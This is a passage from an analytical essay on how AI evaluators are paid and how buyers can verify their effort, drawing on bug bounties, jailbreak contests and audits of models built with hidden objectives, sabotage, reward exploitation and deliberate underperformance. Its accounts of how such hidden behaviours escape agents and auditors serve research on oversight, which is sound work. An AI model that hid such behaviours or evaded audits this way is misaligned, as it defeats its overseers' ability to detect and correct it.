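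A pool breaks the link between a developer's satisfaction and an evaluator's next fee only if the developer does not influence the choice of evaluator. That is harder to achieve in AI than in pollution auditing. Gujarat had many auditors who could measure chimney emissions, but only a few teams can test a model for biological risks, so random assignment might just rotate the work among two or three of them. Developers also have legitimate security reasons to vet evaluators' staff, but this would let them reject the most demanding people. The pool would also need its own right of access, because evaluators would otherwise still have a reason to please developers in order to be invited back.

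Setting up a pool is also politically difficult. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board to assign rating agencies to certain complex securities, so that issuers could no longer shop around. The final law required a study first, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never created the board.

Other industries already have compulsory levies. The PCAOB gets most of its money from charges on listed companies and brokers, which protects it from pressure by any single company but not by the government, which approves its budget. Drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since 1992, and in return the agency accepted deadlines for its reviews. Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, although the FDA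 disputed some of the data. If AI developers financed a pool for evaluations on condition that it never delayed a launch, they could weaken the search for safety problems even if they didn't choose the evaluators.

Two California bills on the supply of AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, became law in September 2026. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models, and AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors. Like Gujarat's certification of its auditors, approval and registration can keep out unqualified firms, but they don't by themselves change who chooses and pays the auditor.

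### Insurers

An insurer that has promised to pay for harm from an AI model has its own reason to want an accurate report. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company has both inspected and insured boilers since 1866, and it loses money if its inspectors miss a crack. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, whose co-founder signed the forum's letter, is trying to combine testing and insurance similarly for AI.

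But an insurer cares only about the losses it covers. In the worked example, a buyer that values finding a serious fault at $4.36 million wants 1,000 hours of testing. An insurer whose policy pays at most $1.09 million would want only 400 hours, and one with a limit of $436,000 would want about three. Both insurers would openly order these shorter searches, even from an evaluator that works every hour ordered.

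Insurance works best for harms that are frequent enough to price and small enough to pay for. Boilers once exploded often, so insurers could learn which inspections prevented explosions. A catastrophe involving an AI model might have no precedent and exceed any policy limit. In 2025, several American insurers sought permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Insurance could also make the developer less careful, since it would no longer bear the full cost of a fault.

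### Governments and donors

A government can consider harm to everyone, not only to the developer or its insurer. Suppose a missed fault would cost the public ten times what it would cost the developer, or $43.6 million. The government would want about 2,000 hours of testing instead of 1,000. The extra hours would cost about $200,000 and catch nine in ten of the faults that a 1,000-hour search misses.

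Governments also have other interests. They buy AI systems, want their own countries' developers to succeed, and may cut an evaluator's budget for political reasons. A government that hires outside evaluators also has the usual buyer's problems, including too few staff to check the work and, in the United States, rules that favour fixed prices. A government's clearest advantage is that it could require developers to give evaluators access, which no private funder can do.

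Philanthropy can pay for work that nobody else will buy, and can begin without a new law. Its main weakness is the small number of donors, many of whom own shares in AI companies or work for them. Donors who worry about AI may also reward alarming results. Such rewards should encourage evaluators to search longer for problems, but might also tempt them to exaggerate. If they do, the developer can expose the false alarm by rerunning the test.

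## Can evaluators be paid for what they find?

A buyer that cannot see effort could pay for results instead, with a bounty for each proven fault or a per-finding bonus on top of ordinary pay. In the stopping model, either raises R, the value of a find to the evaluator, which makes further searching worthwhile.

### Bigger rewards in software security

Software companies have long run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. In July 2024 Google raised its top reward for flaws in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010 and left the lowest tier unchanged. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google's research arm, compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it.

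The study measures elasticity, the percentage change in flaws found divided by the percentage change in the average payment per flaw. For all flaws it was about 0.2, since payments rose by 177% and the number of flaws found rose by only 37%. For reports that Google's reviewers marked as exceptional it was about 1.3, as payments rose by 157% and the number of reports roughly tripled, from 1.5 to 4.7 a month. The elasticity was even higher for flaws in the most sensitive systems, but that estimate is very imprecise. Wang and colleagues suggest that people were already finding most of the easy flaws at the old prices and had more room to look for hard ones.

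Much of the extra high-value work came from existing participants. The number of newcomers did not rise, but a few of them were unusually productive. Wang and colleagues think most participants come across flaws incidentally and need only enough money to make filing a report worthwhile, while a minority of professionals go where the pay is best. An AI developer that raised its bounty might therefore gain a few skilled specialists rather than a larger pool of participants.

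The evidence is observational, and other things may also have changed, such as the number of flaws in Google's software. Two Google programmes that kept their reward tables saw no significant rise in finds, which is some evidence that the new rewards caused the increase elsewhere. When the researchers left out cloud products, the overall increase disappeared but the increase in high-value flaws remained. They counted flaws but did not measure hours, so the study cannot show how much longer anyone searched.

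### Early finds, duplicates and junk

Bounty programmes tend to produce the most finds soon after launch. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 programmes on HackerOne, a platform that connects companies with testers. Discoveries usually peaked within weeks of launch and then fell roughly in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. On that curve, the tenth week would produce about 40% as many finds as the first, and the fifty-second about 21%.

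Later flaws paid more on average, but not enough to offset the difficulty of finding them, so a person's expected payoff from staying with a programme fell. People moved to newer programmes, and existing ones received fewer reports in months when competing programmes launched. An AI developer could lose testers in the same way whenever a competitor opened a bounty on a new model.

Bounties have an advantage over hiring a single team because they can attract more testers. Maillart and colleagues found that doubling the number of participants slightly more than doubled the number of flaws found, while each person found only a limited number in any one programme. They infer that each tester searches in a particular way and soon runs out of flaws they can find that way.

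A crowd also produces a lot of useless reports. Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues note in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (2023) that invalid and duplicate reports waste effort, and that platforms such as HackerOne emerged partly to deal with this. Most reports to Google lead to no confirmed flaw. According to Wang and colleagues, AI tools led to a large number of worthless "slop" reports in 2025, which sometimes overwhelmed reviewers. A developer that offers a bounty doesn't have to monitor testers, but somebody still has to check their reports.

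### AI developers' bounties

AI developers have mostly offered their largest safety bounties for universal jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two contests to defeat filters that block questions about dangerous weapons. In the first, nobody found a single method that drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. The second was a week-long public demonstration with eight questions. Anthropic added cash prizes on the third day, and four participants succeeded on the sixth and seventh days.

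| Programme | Top reward | Participation | Result |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Anthropic, prototype filters | $15,000 | 183 people, over 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic, public demonstration, February 2025 | $20,000 | 339 people, about 3,700 hours | Four passed every question, one with a universal jailbreak; $55,000 paid |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | $25,000 | Apparently not public | Separate results apparently not public |
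| OpenAI, GPT-5, 2025 | $25,000 | Apparently not public | Apparently not public |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5, April 2026 | $25,000 | Apparently not public | Apparently not public |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, from July 2026 | $50,000 | Apparently not public | Apparently not public |

The $55,000 averages about $15 an hour across everyone's time. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that the four who succeeded needed at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average, so they earned around $275 an hour, while the others earned nothing. It also calculates that the later top reward of $26,000 pays $520 an hour to someone who succeeds in 50 hours. If successes were as rare as in the demonstration, paying $26,000 for each would average about $28 an hour across everyone's searching.

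Skilled people evidently have reasons to search besides the expected payment. Maillart and colleagues mention reputation and the prospect of a job. Some people may also enjoy the work or overrate their chances. But these motives may not last for thousands of hours. Later red-teaming of improved filters, which Anthropic does not describe as a bounty, found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours. At $200 an hour, that labour would have cost more than $340,000.

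OpenAI's terms have become more generous. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person with a universal jailbreak for ten biological and chemical safety questions, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answered using several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the top reward but cut the questions to five. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned this into a continuing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI decides whether to pay for partial success.

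### The price of the thousandth hour

In the invented example, if a bounty replaced payment for time, it would have to be about $4.4 million to make the 1,000th hour of testing worthwhile for the tester. That hour costs $200 and has a 1 in 21,800 chance of exposing a fault. This assumes that the tester bears the full cost of each hour and has nothing at stake but the bounty.

The thousandth hour is unlikely to reveal a serious fault, partly because four models in five have none. When a model does have one, the first 999 hours would already have found it nine times out of ten. The first hour is ten times as likely to succeed as the thousandth, so a smaller bounty can still pay for the early hours of the search.

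| Bounty | Hours the tester plans | Share of faults caught | Cost of those hours | Average payment per model |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Below $433,000 | 0 | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| $545,000 | 100 | 21% | $20,000 | $22,000 |
| $1.09 million | 400 | 60% | $80,000 | $131,000 |
| $2.18 million | 700 | 80% | $140,000 | $349,000 |
| $4.36 million | 1,000 | 90% | $200,000 | $785,000 |

The developer pays much more than the search costs because the tester collects the whole bounty even if it finds the fault in the first week. On average, a bounty of $1.11 million would cover the cost of 1,000 hours of searching. But a tester free to stop would do so after just over 400 hours, because the later hours would lose it money.

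Maillart and colleagues describe a possible remedy from the security researcher Andy Ozment, in which the reward rises until somebody claims it. In the example, a bounty that began at $433,000 and doubled with every 300 hours of testing would just cover the cost of each hour, and the developer would pay only $200,000 on average. But a tester that found the fault on the first day could wait and collect ten times as much. Ozment relied on competition to prevent this, since only the first person to report a flaw gets the money. Competition would be weaker in a field with two or three capable teams.

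Actual bounties of $25,000 to $50,000 would not buy even one hour of this tester's time. They make more sense for faults that are common and quicker to find. Suppose every model has a fault, and the chance of missing it halves with every 50 hours of testing. A $25,000 bounty then buys about 40 hours, and a $50,000 bounty about 90. In both examples, doubling the bounty buys one more halving period, which is 50 hours here and 300 in the original.

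A crowd also doesn't reduce the bounty needed for 1,000 hours of searching unless its members search in different ways. If they all search the same way, the last hour has the same slim chance of finding a fault whoever works it, and the second person to find a fault gets nothing.

### What a bounty distorts

A tester paid by bounty has a reason to look for the easiest fault that qualifies. By Davies's figures from AISI, a tester could find 30 jailbreaks for other harmful content in the time it takes to find one for biological misuse, so equal payments would draw testers away from biological misuse. Developers avoid this by fixing the questions in advance, but then testers earn nothing for finding a danger the developer did not think of.

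Paying testers more for worse faults gives them a reason to exaggerate severity. Anthropic acknowledged in 2026 that the industry has no agreed way to grade a jailbreak's severity, and proposed a draft scale from 0 to 4 for cyber jailbreaks. The score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can discover it. Anthropic designed the scale for communication. If it were used to set bounties, a tester could raise their payment by leaking a method, because a confidential technique scores zero for discoverability and a public one gets full marks.

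Proof requirements exclude bad reports, but they also exclude some real faults. In a public programme for other safety problems, OpenAI (2026) requires attacks that hijack a user's AI agent to work at least half the time. An attack that worked one time in ten would not qualify, though a criminal could try it on more people. Anthropic's security bounty likewise pays nothing for a report without enough detail to reproduce the problem. Such rules are reasonable, but they encourage testers to drop a weak lead that might take days to make reliable.

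Even with written rules, the parties can disagree about which findings qualify. Anthropic judged that only one of the four successful methods in its demonstration was clearly universal. It called another borderline and paid extra prizes to two people who did not qualify under the original terms. In June 2026 a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5. According to Kovacs of *SecurityWeek*, Anthropic concluded that some of the examples had not come from that model and that the rest contained only general information already in public sources. Anthropic may well have been right, but it was judging a claim that would embarrass it. If testers expect a developer to reject half of their valid claims, the developer must double the bounty to get the same effort from them.

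Bounties are least useful for null results. A tester that finds nothing has no financial reason to record what it tried, and an unclaimed bounty may mean that the model is sound or that nobody looked very hard. Anthropic's null result is more informative because it estimated the hours people spent. But the estimated 3,000 hours from 183 people average about 16 hours each, roughly half the 33 hours that the quickest winner needed in the later demonstration. Many people may also have repeated the same early steps.

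### Adding a bonus to ordinary pay

A buyer can pay for the evaluator's hours and add a bonus for proven faults. If the evaluator bears 10% of its costs, an hour costs it $20, and a bonus of about $436,000 would be enough to keep it working until the 1,000th hour. Under a cost-plus contract, an hour costs it nothing, so even a small bonus gives it some reason to keep working up to the limit on hours.

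Once testers are paid for their hours, a bonus mainly affects how well they use them, and a modest one has little effect. In the earlier illustration based on Levin and Tadelis's model, bored testers find only as much in 1,000 hours as a motivated team finds in 500. Working properly would raise their chance of finding a fault in a given AI model from 13.7% to 18.0%. With a $50,000 bonus, they would gain about $2,200 on average, or roughly $2 an hour. By Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument, a bonus large enough to matter would also draw attention away from unrewarded work such as documenting failed attacks. An award fee could reward that documentation instead.

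Evaluators could also be paid for accuracy that is judged later, which rewards a careful null result as well as a find. The Gujarat accuracy bonus did this with repeat measurements. An AI developer could hold back part of the fee and cancel it if a serious fault came to light within, say, a year. In the example, stopping at 400 hours instead of 1,000 raises the chance of missing a fault from 2.0% to 7.9%. Even if the whole $220,000 fee were at risk and every missed fault came to light, stopping early would add only about $13,000 to the evaluator's expected loss in fees, while saving it $120,000 under a fixed price. The penalty would need to be about $2 million to make the two searches equally profitable, which is more than a small nonprofit could pay.

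The developer could instead ask for the probability that a serious fault remains, and later deduct money in proportion to the square of the error. An evaluator that knew it had stopped at 400 hours would do best to report the true 9.0%, not the 2.4% that a full search would justify. But with $100,000 at stake, giving the lower figure would cost it only about $440 on average. Any such scheme would work better with faults the developer had planted, because the developer would not have to wait for real ones to emerge.

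### Should contingent pay be banned?

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 2026 calls on embedded evaluators to refuse "any form of payment or other reward contingent on the evaluator's findings". OpenAI had adopted a similar policy by November 2025. It offered every outside assessor payment or free use of its models, but never made payment depend on the results. OpenAI treats red-teaming of safeguards as a separate activity, so it can follow this policy for assessors and still pay bounties for jailbreaks.

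The Forum's clause treats two very different incentives alike. A bonus for a clean report gives an evaluator a reason to stop early and to hide any fault it has already found, and the buyer has no easy way to check that the evaluator earned the bonus. A bonus for a proven fault gives the evaluator a reason to keep searching, and anyone with access to the model can rerun the attack before the buyer pays.

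Banning the second kind would rule out bonuses that could offset what an evaluator loses by reporting faults. Suppose again that reporting a serious fault displeases the developer and loses the evaluator $500,000 in future profit. A $500,000 bonus for each proven fault would cancel that loss. Because a full search finds a fault in 18% of models, the bonus would cost $90,000 per job on average, and whoever paid it could reduce the fixed fee to compensate. A developer that dislikes bad news is unlikely to offer such a bonus, but a shared pool or a government might, and the clause would prevent an embedded evaluator from accepting it.

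There are still good reasons for a simple ban. A developer could define a "proven fault" so narrowly that the bonus steered testers away from its worst problems. Readers might also distrust an alarming report from an evaluator that earned half a million dollars for what it found. An embedded evaluator has to give a balanced account of many risks, including the ones it could not test, and most of that account would earn no bonus. The ban also sacrifices little testing time, because in the example paying for 1,000 hours directly costs $220,000, while getting them through a flat bounty costs an average of $785,000.

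A ban on pay that depends on findings cannot make an evaluator indifferent to them, because they may still affect its donations and future access. A narrower clause could forbid any reward for a favourable report but let an independent funder pay for faults that a third party had reproduced. The funder would then need rules for what counts as a fault, and someone other than the developer to settle disputes.

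## How can a buyer check the effort behind a report?

Paying for hours removes the evaluator's reason to stop early, and paying for proven faults adds a reason to continue. Under either contract, most reports will list no faults, and the buyer can't tell from such a report how good the search was, so it has to check the work. Timesheets and computing records can show that people and machines were busy, but planting known faults and seeing whether the evaluator finds them comes closer to measuring whether the search would have caught a real one.

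### Minimum hours, staff and computing

The buyer can specify inputs in the contract, such as 1,000 hours of work by named people and a minimum number of attempts at each task. These terms are easy to draft, and they make stopping early riskier, because an evaluator that works only 400 hours must then admit to a breach or lie.

In the Greek audit records, longer audits went with less inflated profits, which suggests that more hours improve quality somewhat. But how well a minimum number of hours works depends on the number the buyer picks. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) describes the same difficulty in managing teams of AI agents. Users can easily cap what an agent spends, but they usually have no good way to tell in advance how much spending will give the best quality for the money.

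An evaluator can also meet a contract's minimum requirements without searching well. For example, it can name its best red-teamer in the contract but have that person do little more than join the weekly call.

### Time records open to audit

Payroll and usage records can contradict a false timesheet. An embedded evaluator also leaves traces such as door-pass records and log-ins on company laptops. But a developer that studies those traces also learns which subjects the evaluator is pursuing. An outside accountant could avoid this by examining the traces instead and reporting only the totals.

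Such an audit is good at catching invented hours, but a script that queries the model overnight can make it look as if staff were working when they weren't. Records can also understate the work if staff at an evaluator paid a fixed price leave hours off their timesheets, as junior auditors sometimes do.

### Complete test logs

A complete log holds every prompt and reply, each version of the evaluator's tools, and notes on how the testers handled anything odd. The developer can look for gaps by comparing the log with the usage records on its own servers. Reading the log takes much more work than storing it.

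An experiment at Anthropic suggests that much depends on how the test transcripts are read. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and added two harmless versions. An automated agent tested the models using about 700 starting instructions, which produced about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who did not know which models were saboteurs then had two hours to classify them, and got all five right.

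The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent almost always flagged the sabotage by the other two in its notes on individual transcripts, but it left that evidence out when it summarised thousands of conversations, many of them slightly strange. The researcher found the sabotage by opening the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

Two evaluators could therefore hand over identical logs but reach opposite conclusions because only one had read the worst transcripts. A buyer can also have an expert read them, which costs $400 for two hours at the rate in the worked example. This check would probably be less effective against a model that hid its sabotage, a case Treutlein and colleagues did not test.

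Logs contain the evaluator's private test questions. A developer that keeps the questions could train its next model on them, even by accident, which would make the test useless. To avoid this, a third party could hold the log. An evaluator could also fake its notes by using an AI model to write convincing accounts of follow-up work that nobody did.

### Repeat testing by a second evaluator

Unlike a back-check in Gujarat, repeating the whole search in the worked example would cost as much as the original, $220,000, and would reveal little about the first evaluator.

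A buyer could have a second evaluator run a full 1,000-hour search on models that received a null result. The second evaluator would find a fault in 2.2% of these models if the first search also took 1,000 hours, and in 8.1% if the first search stopped at 400 hours. By the statistical standard used earlier, distinguishing an evaluator who searches for 1,000 hours from one who stops at 400 would take about 216 repeat searches of each one's null results, at a cost of more than $47 million per evaluator.

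It makes more sense to repeat small parts of the work, chosen at random after the report arrives. For named tests, the second evaluator can rerun a few tasks and compare scores. For open-ended work, it can reread transcripts. Suppose 2% of the transcripts contain something a careful tester would have followed up, and the first evaluator ignored all of it. A reader of 150 random transcripts would have a 95% chance of finding at least one example. Reading them at ten minutes each would take 25 hours and cost $5,000.

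Checking the transcripts won't show a buyer that the tester failed to think of a good line of attack, because transcripts only record the attacks the tester tried.

### Several evaluators in parallel

If two teams search the same model separately, the buyer can compare their lists to estimate what share of the faults each team catches. Suppose one team finds 12 minor faults, the other finds 10, and 8 faults are on both lists. The first team found 8 of the second team's 10, which suggests that it catches about 80% of faults. The second team found 8 of the first team's 12, which suggests about 67%.

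The estimate overstates how thorough the teams were if some faults are easy for everyone to find, because their lists then overlap more than they would if all faults were equally hard to find. The method also fails when neither team finds anything, which is the usual outcome for serious faults.

Hiring two teams for 1,000 hours each doubles the cost, so the buyer could instead give each team 500 hours. If the teams search in different ways, together they catch 90% of faults, the same as one team working 1,000 hours. If both work through the same list of standard attacks, they catch only 69%.

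Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, offers some evidence that searching in parallel helps. A single AI agent uncovered a model's hidden goal in only 13% of runs and tended to fixate on early guesses. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. That is roughly the chance that at least one of four fully independent runs would succeed (43%).

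Parallel teams may also rely on each other to catch problems. A team that knows another is looking has less to fear from missing one, unless the buyer compares their findings and rewards each team separately. In a small field where most people know one another, the teams could also agree to put in less effort.

### Planted faults

A buyer can directly measure how thorough a search is by hiding faults for the evaluator to find. Suppose the developer hides ten faults in a copy of the model, each exactly as hard to find as a real one. On average, an evaluator that works 1,000 hours finds nine of them, and one that stops at 400 hours finds six.

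Chance affects these counts, so the buyer needs a pass mark. The table gives the chance that each search reaches it.

| Faults planted | Pass mark | Full search passes | 400-hour search passes |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 3 | 73% | 22% |
| 5 | 4 | 92% | 34% |
| 10 | 8 | 93% | 17% |
| 20 | 16 | 96% | 5% |

By planting ten faults in the model, a buyer can identify a short search from a single engagement 83% of the time, while wrongly failing a full search 7% of the time. With ordinary reports, the buyer would need about 565 engagements with each evaluator to tell the two apart as reliably. The buyer needs to know beforehand that a full search finds about nine of the ten faults, perhaps by giving the same model to a team it trusts. The figures also assume that finding one planted fault doesn't make the others easier to find. If one technique exposes all ten, the test is little better than planting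 one.

Airport security uses planted faults to test screeners. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security got mock weapons and explosives past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Ordinary screening results could not have exposed this failure rate, because hardly any passengers carry a bomb.

Planted faults also make it riskier for an evaluator to soften its report. If the evaluator can't tell planted faults from real ones, any fault it hides may be one the buyer already knows about.

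The buyer can also deduct pay for each planted fault the evaluator misses. If the evaluator bears 25% of its costs and gains nothing from finding real faults, a deduction of $21,800 per missed fault makes working all 1,000 hours its most profitable choice. Under a fixed price, the deduction would have to be about $87,000, still only a fiftieth of the $4.36 million bounty on real faults that would make the thousandth hour worthwhile. The deduction can be smaller because there are certain to be ten planted faults, whereas only one model in five has a real one. Read literally, though, the AI Evaluator Forum's ban on pay that depends on findings would also rule out these deductions.

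### Experiments with hidden behaviours

AI researchers have already built models with hidden faults and tested whether auditors could find them. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published in March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong. Three found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which had only black-box access, did not.

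Later experiments used more models and, in most cases, AI agents as auditors.

| Experiment | Hidden behaviour | Auditor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues, March 2025 | One objective, in one model | Four human teams | Three teams found it |
| Anthropic, July 2025 | The same objective | AI agents | Found in 13% of single runs, 42% when pooled |
| Anthropic, July 2025 | Ten behaviours | AI agent, with human review | Seven found |
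| Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* | Deliberate underperformance on tests | One human team, ten models | Too few trials to give a rate |
| Treutlein and colleagues, January 2026 | Sabotage, in three of five models | One researcher with an AI agent | All five sorted correctly |
| Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench* | One of 14 behaviours in each of 56 models | AI agent | Found in 35.5% of runs, 58.0% with the best tool |

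These experiments show that developers can plant faults that are neither obvious nor impossible to find. They also show why it is hard to estimate success rates from human auditors' results. Expert auditors are scarce, and a team that has learned the answer can't repeat the test. Taylor and colleagues had only one team searching for models that hid their abilities, and they say their results cannot provide a detection rate.

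*AuditBench* solved this problem by using an agent that started each investigation afresh. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each copy of an open-weight model, Llama 3.3 70B, one of 14 secret habits, such as inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They taught each habit in two ways and used two methods to train the model not to confess, which produced 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation counted as successful if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right, which is a generous standard.

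The way the researchers planted the habits greatly affected the agent's success rate. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 habits. A buyer therefore can't assume its planted faults are as hard to find as real ones.

Misjudging how hard the planted faults are to find could make the test worthless. Suppose that, in the worked example, the chance of missing a planted fault halves every 100 hours, while the chance of missing a real one still halves every 300. An evaluator that stops at 400 hours would find about 9.4 of the ten planted faults and pass 98% of the time. The result would look to the developer like proof of a thorough search, even though the evaluator had missed 40% of the real faults.

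Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be too easy to find, because this sort of narrow training leaves traces inside a model that researchers can detect. An evaluator with access to both the planted copy and the ordinary version could compare them to find what had changed. Each model in the study also had only one hidden behaviour. Planting ten in the same model might make it act so oddly that testers guessed it had been altered.

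Planting faults can also change how people search. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported that people looking for objects in images missed 30% of them when only 1% of images contained one, but 7% when half did. Testers who expect ten faults may search better than they would on an ordinary job. This helps a buyer who plants faults regularly, but a single test would overstate how well the evaluator usually works.

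Someone other than the developer should probably plant the faults and keep the list of them. A developer could plant easy faults to get a flattering report, or faults that nobody would find to cut the fee. The evaluator also needs some time with an unaltered copy of the model, because the training that plants the faults might change the model's behavior in other ways.

### Published accounts of effort

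Regulators and customers who read a published report can't inspect timesheets or plant faults for the evaluator to find, so they depend on what the evaluator discloses. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard list of disclosures: who the evaluators were, how the developer chose them, how they were paid, what access they had, and how much time, money and computing they could use.

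Staufer and colleagues examined 20 reports from 2023 to early 2025. Only seven specified the resources available to the evaluators. Only three gave details of how evaluators were selected, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and even those details tended to concern people hired for comparison with the model. Of 21 laws, standards and company policies, only two called for disclosure of access and resources.

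A disclosure form costs far less than a second evaluation, but filling it in takes time that a small team may not have. One expert interviewed for *Audit Cards* pointed out that time spent is hard to measure when an evaluation is chaotic. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge a larger weakness, which is that readers can't easily verify what an evaluator discloses. Still, a colleague could expose a published figure as a lie if, for example, the evaluator reported 1,000 hours after working 400.

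METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic gives much of this information. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the assessment for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews. At 40 hours a week, that is roughly 1,100 hours, close to the size of the job in the worked example. Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

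The assessment also discloses some of its limits. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities. A team member who had been in talks with Anthropic about a job declined its offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also warned that criticising Anthropic's redactions could affect its future access.

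A reader can use such details to judge choices that would otherwise be hidden. For example, Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR relied on records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. That may have been sensible for a study of the pace of research, but it would be a serious gap in a search for dangerous behaviour.

Redactions limit what readers can check. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment, but METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether the findings depended on it. A table in the assessment lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Anthropic argues more generally that some safety information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so evaluators should see it and publish their reasoned conclusions. Readers then have to trust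 METR's judgment on the central question, regardless of how many hours it worked.

Redactions do not always matter this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of four developers, states that the developers withheld nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the November assessment, describes every redaction that mattered. These statements let a reader tell a report with little evidence from one whose evidence is confidential, but only if the reader believes the evaluator.

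### Auditing the auditors

An outside body could check evaluators on behalf of readers who have no access. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB, which inspects American financial auditors. The government would give final approval to the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation for poor work. They also want developers, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for independent checks of audit quality and publish the results.

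Such a body could not inspect every evaluation in depth, but it might not have to. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a small chance of a large penalty can deter as well as a high chance of a small one. The penalty must be at least

penalty = gain from cheating / (chance of inspection × chance that an inspection detects it)

In the worked example, an evaluator gains $120,000 by doing 400 hours of work and claiming 1,000. Suppose a thorough inspection costs $20,000 and detects this four times out of five. If the body inspects one job in ten, the penalty must be $1.5 million to offset the gain, which equals the profit on 75 jobs. If it inspects every second job, $300,000 is enough. Inspecting that often would add an average of $10,000, or about 5%, to the cost of each evaluation. Since a small nonprofit could not pay $1.5 million, frequent inspections with moderate penalties would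 suit this field better than rare inspections with very large ones.

Evaluators should not be able to predict which jobs the inspecting body will check. In 1989, Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed, in a model of insurance and tax reports, that the best inspection scheme is random and rewards people found to be truthful. The body could still inspect null results more often than reports of faults, because the developer can confirm a fault by rerunning the test.

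Some evidence suggests that the prospect of inspection improves financial audits. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) studied foreign auditors of US-listed companies, comparing those open to PCAOB inspection with those in countries that barred the inspectors. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. The countries differed in other ways, but the result suggests that inspectors can affect audits they never examine.

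Inspectors can check financial auditors' work against detailed standards, but they would have less to go on with AI evaluators. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Without such methods, inspectors may end up checking paperwork, and evaluators will learn to produce good paperwork. The few people able to judge an evaluation properly may also have worked for the evaluator, its rival or the developer.

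### When AI agents do the testing

Some kinds of effort are much easier to verify when AI agents do the work. A computer can log everything an agent does, and the agent gains nothing by stopping early. The buyer can also restart the same agent from the same point, which isn't possible with a human team, so a second evaluator can repeat the search for little more than the cost of computing.

The evaluator decides which model to use as the agent, which tools to give it and what to tell it to look for. In *AuditBench*, the agent could always write up to 25,000 tokens, but its success rate ranged from 22.3% with an unhelpful tool to 58.0% with the best one. This limit excluded text returned by the tools, so total computing varied. But a buyer that counted only the agent's own tokens would have seen little difference between a poor search and a good one.

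Extra material can make an agent search less. When Sheshadri and colleagues supplied summaries of 50 conversations from another auditing program, the agent questioned the model about a third as often in runs where it read them as in ordinary runs. Overall success fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. In other tests, the agent left one available tool unused in two-thirds of its runs. The best tools generated varied prompts automatically, so the agent did not have to think of them itself. The log of a later evaluation would not show the work of designing and refining those tools.

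Before an engagement, the buyer could test the design of the evaluator's agent by asking the evaluator to fix the agent's settings and run it many times on models with secretly planted faults. The share of faults caught would measure how well the whole system works, which reflects the work of building it that the buyer can't see. The faults would have to be new, because an evaluator could tune its agent to a public collection such as *AuditBench*. Anthropic acknowledges a milder version of this problem, since it developed its investigator agent on the same hidden-goal test it used to measure the agent's success.

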